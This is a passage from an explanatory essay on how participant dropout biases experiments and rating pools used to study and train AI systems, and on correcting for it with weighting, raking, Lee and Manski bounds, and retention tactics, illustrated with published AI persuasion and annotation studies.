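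If a company hires only raters who agree with its staff and then presents their ratings as the public's verdict, it shifts responsibility onto a public that had little say. Coyne calls this a form of "responsibility laundering". Chalkidis observes that Anthropic has described its training as aligning Claude "with human values". An unrepresentative rater pool doesn't by itself disprove that description, because Anthropic has relied partly on written principles rather than ratings for this training.

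Coyne recommends separate groups of raters for separate questions. A developer could ask pharmacists about doses, its own staff about tone, and a random sample of the public about offensiveness. This would cost more than sending every question to one team, and someone would still have to decide what to do when the groups' answers conflict. But the developer would also know where to spend money on preventing dropout. A pharmacist who resigns can be replaced by another pharmacist, but replacing a less educated member of the public with whoever is willing to finish would make the sample less representative.

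## Detecting and correcting the bias

Researchers can measure dropout only if they know who started. Some survey companies provide only completed questionnaires, so Lo and colleagues advise researchers to negotiate beforehand for at least basic information about the people who left.

### Counting from assignment onward

Dropouts should be counted from random assignment, because anyone who leaves after that may have left because of the condition they were assigned to. Counting from a later point can miss some of them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) assigned online participants to chat with a persuader, either an AI model or a human. People assigned to a human were less likely to get a partner, because a human had to be free. The study's attrition rates of 3.5% to 5.0% cover only people who got a partner, so they leave out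 anyone who gave up waiting. In a separate check, the researchers found that neither the missed matches nor the longer wait changed the AI's advantage.

Researchers should also report dropout for each education group within each arm. An overall dropout rate of 20% could mean that half of a small group left and a tenth of everyone else did. This requires asking about education before assigning participants to arms. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) assigned 917 Prolific workers to five versions of a labelling task and asked for demographic details at the end. When these questions come last, people who quit leave no record of their education, and Prolific hides the demographics of participants who withdraw.

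Small studies have little power to detect differential attrition, even with the right records. If 25% of the less educated people in an arm drop out, compared with 15% of the others, a study needs about 250 people in each education group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. To show that the gap exists in one arm but not the other, it needs about 450 people in each education group in each arm.

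The timing of dropout can also help explain it. Lo and colleagues wrote software that plots missing answers question by question in each arm. In one of their made-up examples, the treated arm is missing 20.3% of its answers and the control arm 10.2%. The plot shows that a run of participants in the treated arm dropped out one after another, which suggests a temporary technical fault rather than a reaction to the treatment.

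### Unequal rates and unequal composition

Ghanem and colleagues check for bias by comparing participants as they were before the experiment, ideally on the outcome itself, because dropout rates alone don't show whether the results are biased. If researchers want to know the effect on those who stayed, the stayers in both arms should have started out alike, and so should the leavers. Stayers should also have started out like leavers if researchers want the effect on everyone who entered.

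The paper illustrates this with Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid poor families if their children attended school and family members visited health centres. Its evaluation lost about 18% of children and 16% of adults across three follow-up surveys. For both outcomes, the dropout rates in the two arms were within a percentage point of each other. These were the groups' starting points:

| Before the programme | Stayed, programme | Stayed, control | Left, programme | Left, control |
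|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children enrolled in school | 87.8% | 87.4% | 61.5% | 60.5% |
| Adults in paid work | 46.3% | 46.8% | 47.2% | 48.6% |

Children who left the study were much less likely to have been in school, but this was equally true in both arms. The estimated 4.6 percentage point gain in enrolment is therefore credible for the children who stayed but may not hold for those who left. Adults who left were similar at the start to those who stayed, so there is no sign that the employment result applies only to those who stayed. Ghanem and colleagues recommend testing each outcome separately because the same study can pass the test for one outcome and fail it for another.

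Ghanem and colleagues reviewed field experiments and found that 68% of those that tested composition looked only at the participants who stayed. Those who left are informative too, because if they differ between the arms, the treatment probably affected who left. About three quarters of these experiments also tested characteristics one at a time, 17 on average, without correcting for the number of tests. With 17 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, a study with no bias has a 58% chance of at least one false alarm.

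A study can pass a composition test and still be biased, because the arms may differ in something nobody measured, such as carefulness. The test is also harder to apply to AI ratings, because participants have no opinion of a response before reading it. To address this, researchers could ask everyone to rate the same few responses before assignment, then compare the ratings of those who stay with those who leave.

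### Weighting the people who stayed

Researchers can weight an experiment by education, as pollsters do. For each education group, they calculate

weight = share of the target population / share of the people who finished

In the earlier hypothetical study, dropout rates of 74% and 40% cut the less-educated share of the sample from 50% to 30.2%. Less-educated participants therefore get a weight of 0.5/0.302, or 1.65, and everyone else gets 0.5/0.698, or 0.72.

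*Raking* extends this to several characteristics. Researchers adjust the weights until education matches the population, then do the same for age and gender, and repeat the cycle until all three match at once. They need only the population totals for each characteristic, not the number of people with each combination.

*Inverse-propensity weighting* counts each person who finishes 1/p times, where p is their estimated chance of finishing. In the same example, the less educated count 1/0.26 = 3.85 times and the others 1/0.60 = 1.67 times. Both methods give the less educated 2.3 times the weight of the others, and only this ratio affects an average. Researchers can estimate p from anything they recorded before people dropped out, including attitudes that no census measures. But these weights only restore the mix of people who started, which may not match the population, as in the German experiment.

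In the study of medical chatbots in India, the same dropout would have raised the chatbot Verity's share of the vote from 46% to 53%. Weighting would bring it back to 46% if the people who stayed were typical of their group.

If the less educated people who stay have different preferences from those who leave, weighting corrects only part of the error. Suppose that 45% of the less educated people who stay prefer Verity, compared with 22% of those who leave, so that the group's overall figure is still 28%. Weighting gives the sample the right share of less educated people, but it lowers Verity's result only from 58% to 54.5%, so Verity still wins a vote that it should have lost.

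Weighting by education can make the error larger. Suppose half of each education group prefers Verity, but 80% of the less educated people who stay in the study do. Weighting then moves the estimate from 59% to 65%, further from the true 50%, because it gives more influence to less educated people who aren't typical of their group.

Weighting also reduces precision. Researchers calculate the size of an equally precise unweighted sample by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of the squared weights. In the German AI arm, restoring the 21 least educated finishers to 18.9% of the total would make the 360 finishers about as informative as 275 unweighted ones. If one of those 21 people changed their answer to a yes-or-no question, the result would move by 0.9 percentage points instead of 0.3.

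Weighting changed a conclusion in one AI experiment. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) studied people who believed a conspiracy theory about the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk, an American activist. Some talked with an AI that argued against the theory, and the rest either chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic or read a list of facts. About a month later, 872 of the 1,042 believers answered a follow-up survey. Those who had talked with the AI that argued against the theory scored 3.3 points lower on a 100-point scale of belief in other popular conspiracy theories (p = 0.044).

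The researchers then weighted each person by the inverse of their estimated chance of returning, based on their beliefs before and after the conversation, education, age and other traits. The difference fell to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.16). It lost significance mainly because the estimate was smaller. The weights reduced precision almost not at all, since the weighted sample was as informative as an unweighted sample of 862 people.

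Weighting works only if the participants who stayed can represent those who left. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, on the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, 27 believers quit partway through and none returned for the follow-up. Researchers can give more weight to returning participants who resemble those 27 in age or education, but none of the returning participants had reacted to the study by quitting.

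### Weighting AI training data

Developers could apply the same weights to safety labels and preference ratings. *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) proposes this and two other remedies. The first is to recruit a wider range of raters, though many people have no interest in labelling data for AI. The second is to give raters better instructions and feedback so that they judge more alike, but this is expensive and removes disagreement that may be worth learning from. Weighting keeps the disagreement, but developers have to record the traits that affect both who takes part and how they judge. Some crowdworkers give false answers about themselves to protect their privacy.

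Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested a simple form of weighting that copies labels from under-represented raters. They imagined a population in which half of people are quick to see a tweet as offensive and half are slow to. For each of 3,000 real tweets, they simulated six labels from each type and then deleted three from the quick type. This left the quick type with a third of the labels instead of half, so they restored the balance by copying each of its labels once, which doubled its weight.

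The researchers trained models to estimate the probability that a person would find a tweet offensive. Models trained on the unbalanced labels gave less accurate probabilities than models trained on the full set, and the gap grew as the two types of rater disagreed more. Copying labels removed nearly all of the extra error. The models sorted tweets into offensive and inoffensive about equally well, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the problem. For hate speech, which was rarer in the data, copying didn't help overall, though it seemed to help on tweets the original raters had disagreed about.

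This was a favourable test because the researchers deleted the quick type's labels at random, so the remaining labels were typical of that type. That may not be true when real raters quit. Copying works just as well for preference votes if the raters who remain are typical of their group. In the earlier example of 100 chatbot users, dropout reduced the plain answer's share from 52% to 47.5%. Copying the votes of the 20 remaining less educated raters brings it back to 28 + 24 = 52 votes out of 100. But those 100 votes come from only 80 people, so they are less precise than votes from 100 people would be.

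In a conference talk, Eckman (2025) called for more research on which population developers should weight to and how to use weights in training. The choice of population depends on whom the developer wants the model to serve, so developers can't make it from statistics alone.

### Lee bounds

Lee bounds, which the economist David Lee published in 2009, give a range for the effect instead of a single corrected estimate. They don't require participants who stay to resemble those who drop out.

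In the German experiment, 49% of the AI arm and 83% of the control arm did their task. Suppose that each arm had 100 people, so that 49 finished the AI task and 83 finished the control task. The method assumes that being assigned to the AI arm can drive people away but never persuades anyone to stay. Everyone who would finish the AI task would then also finish the control task. About 49 of the 83 control finishers would have finished either task, and the other 34 would have quit the AI arm. A fair comparison would leave those 34 out:

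share to trim = 1 − lower finishing rate / higher finishing rate = 1 − 0.49/0.83 ≈ 41%

Researchers don't know which 34 control participants to remove, so they try both extremes. Removing the 34 with the highest scores gives the lowest possible control average and therefore the largest possible effect of AI, while removing the 34 with the lowest scores gives the smallest possible effect. The true effect lies between these bounds, apart from sampling error.

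If outcomes in the trimmed arm follow a normal distribution, the width of the range in standard deviations is

width = 2 × φ(z) / (1 − share trimmed)

where z is the point above which the trimmed share of the distribution lies, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at that point. The width depends heavily on how unequal the finishing rates are:

| Finishing rates | Share trimmed | z | φ(z) | Width of the range |
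|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% and 83% | 41% | 0.23 | 0.389 | 1.3 standard deviations |
| 95% and 97% | 2.1% | 2.04 | 0.050 | 0.1 standard deviations |

With the German rates, the bounds lie about 0.66 standard deviations either side of the observed difference, so an observed effect would have to be larger than that to rule out zero, however large the study. The AI assistant's effects on office work in Argentina (0.83 and 1.24 standard deviations) would be large enough, but most effects on opinions would not. With finishing rates of 95% and 97%, an observed effect of 0.2 standard deviations would have bounds of about 0.15 and 0.25.

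Lee bounds apply only to people who would finish the experiment whichever arm they were assigned to. In the German experiment, that is at most half of the participants and about a quarter of the least educated, the group the researchers were worried about, so even narrow bounds would leave out most of that group.

The assumption that dropout runs in one direction can also fail in AI experiments. Some people quit because they have to use AI, while others, like some of METR's developers, refuse to work without it. If an experiment includes both kinds of people, the bounds can be too narrow. In the earlier gun-control example, one arm lost opponents and the other lost equally many supporters, so the method trims nobody and returns the false 25-point effect as if it were exact.

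Researchers who doubt the assumption can use wider bounds, named after the economist Charles Manski. They calculate these by filling in every missing answer with the most extreme value possible, in one direction and then the other. For a yes-or-no question, the range is as wide as the two arms' shares of missing answers added together. With the German rates, that is 51 + 17 = 68 percentage points, which is nearly useless. With finishing rates of 95% and 97%, it is 5 + 3 = 8 points.

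### Results that survived the bounds

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI models shifted people's views on British policies by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, on a 100-point scale. In the first two of the four experiments, more people dropped out of conversations with humans than with AI. The Lee bounds on the AI's advantage were still entirely above zero.

This is what we would expect from the second worked case. If the arms had kept 95% and 97% of their participants, and people's views had a standard deviation of 25 points, the bounds on the 4.6-point advantage would be about 3.3 and 5.9. When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's advantage over human persuaders had shrunk to 1.5 points, but it again remained after both weighting and bounding.

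Dropout was more uneven in the study by Costello, Rabb and colleagues. In the Trump experiment, 32 people left the arm in which the AI argued against their theory, 3 left the unrelated chat and nobody left the fact list. The researchers had assigned twice as many people to the first arm as to each of the others, so the dropout rates were about 8% in that arm and just under 2% in the unrelated chat.

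Their main analysis assumed that people who left had kept their original beliefs. This sounds cautious, but it would overstate the effect if some people became more convinced of the theory and then quit. The researchers therefore also calculated Lee bounds for participants who had believed a conspiracy theory at the start. The table shows how much lower belief was after arguing with the AI, in points out of 100:

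| Experiment and comparison | Share trimmed | Difference among finishers | Lee bounds | Bounds with sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, unrelated chat | 8.1% | 9.1 | 7.5 to 12.0 | 2.8 to 16.6 |
| Trump, fact list | 10.2% | 4.6 | 1.8 to 9.0 | −3.5 to 13.9 |
| Kirk, unrelated chat | 0.7% | 8.0 | 7.4 to 8.2 | 3.8 to 11.7 |
| Kirk, fact list | 2.4% | 6.2 | 5.6 to 7.6 | 2.3 to 10.9 |

The AI's advantage over the unrelated chat holds up in both experiments, but its advantage over the fact list holds up only in the Kirk experiment. In the Trump experiment, dropout and chance together could explain the advantage over the fact list.

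The one-direction assumption is also slightly doubtful here. In the Trump experiment, believers were less likely to finish the argument with the AI than the unrelated chat. In the Kirk experiment, they were slightly more likely to finish the argument (97.2% against 96.5%), though that gap may be chance. Both kinds of dropout could still occur in the same experiment if some people quit because an AI contradicts them and others quit because they see no point in debating cats and dogs with it.

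### Keeping people in the study

Researchers would do better to prevent dropout than to correct for it. Lo and colleagues suggest running a pilot, using debriefing questions or focus groups to learn why people leave, and then fixing the cause. If people leave because the study sends them to an outside website, researchers can put a chat window on the survey page instead. They can also include Zhou and Fishbach's warning about quitting, which takes little effort to add.

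Researchers can also have everyone practise before assignment. A short warm-up task may make people more reluctant to quit later, because they have already put in some effort, and Lo and colleagues cite some evidence that this works online. Practice also leads some people to drop out before assignment instead of after it. If the German researchers had asked everyone to open a chatbot and copy a link before assigning them to arms, many of the people who left the AI arm would probably have left then.

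This keeps the arms comparable by narrowing the population in all of them. If the practice task had driven out the same people as the AI task did, the least educated would have made up about 6% of every arm, and the result would still have described mostly better educated people who were willing to use a chatbot. Researchers should therefore also report how many people they lost before assignment. In the Kirk experiment, attention checks excluded 188 people before assignment, compared with 43 who quit afterwards.

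Researchers can also let people refuse the task without leaving the study. The German survey could have let people in the AI arm skip the chatbot, answer the remaining questions and collect part of the fee. The researchers would then have had an outcome for nearly everyone and could have compared the arms as assigned, including the people who skipped the chatbot.

That comparison measures the effect of being asked to use AI, which is smaller than the effect of using it. If the chatbot changes its users' answers by 10 points and half of the people asked to use it do so, the average difference is 5 points. With partial pay, some people might also skip a task they would otherwise have done. The British study of political chatbots, which let people stop early on full pay, had little dropout. But everyone had the same terms, so the study can't show how much they helped.

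For those who still leave, researchers can follow up a random sample and offer them more money to answer. If the German researchers had randomly picked 75 of the 374 people who left the AI arm and persuaded all 75 to answer, each would have stood for about five leavers:

average for the whole arm = 0.49 × average of stayers + 0.51 × average of the 75

This does not require assuming that the people who left resemble those who stayed. The estimate would cover everyone who entered, but its margin of error on a yes-or-no question would be about 6 percentage points, compared with just under 4 if all 734 people had answered.

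Some of the 75 would probably refuse again. If 60 answered, the researchers would still lack answers from a fifth of the leavers, or about 10% of the arm. Filling in those missing answers with the lowest and then the highest possible scores gives a range of 10 points for the arm's average, compared with 51 points without the follow-up. The method suits questions that people can answer without doing the task, such as their opinion of an energy law. To learn what the leavers would have thought of the chatbot, the researchers would have to persuade them to use it.
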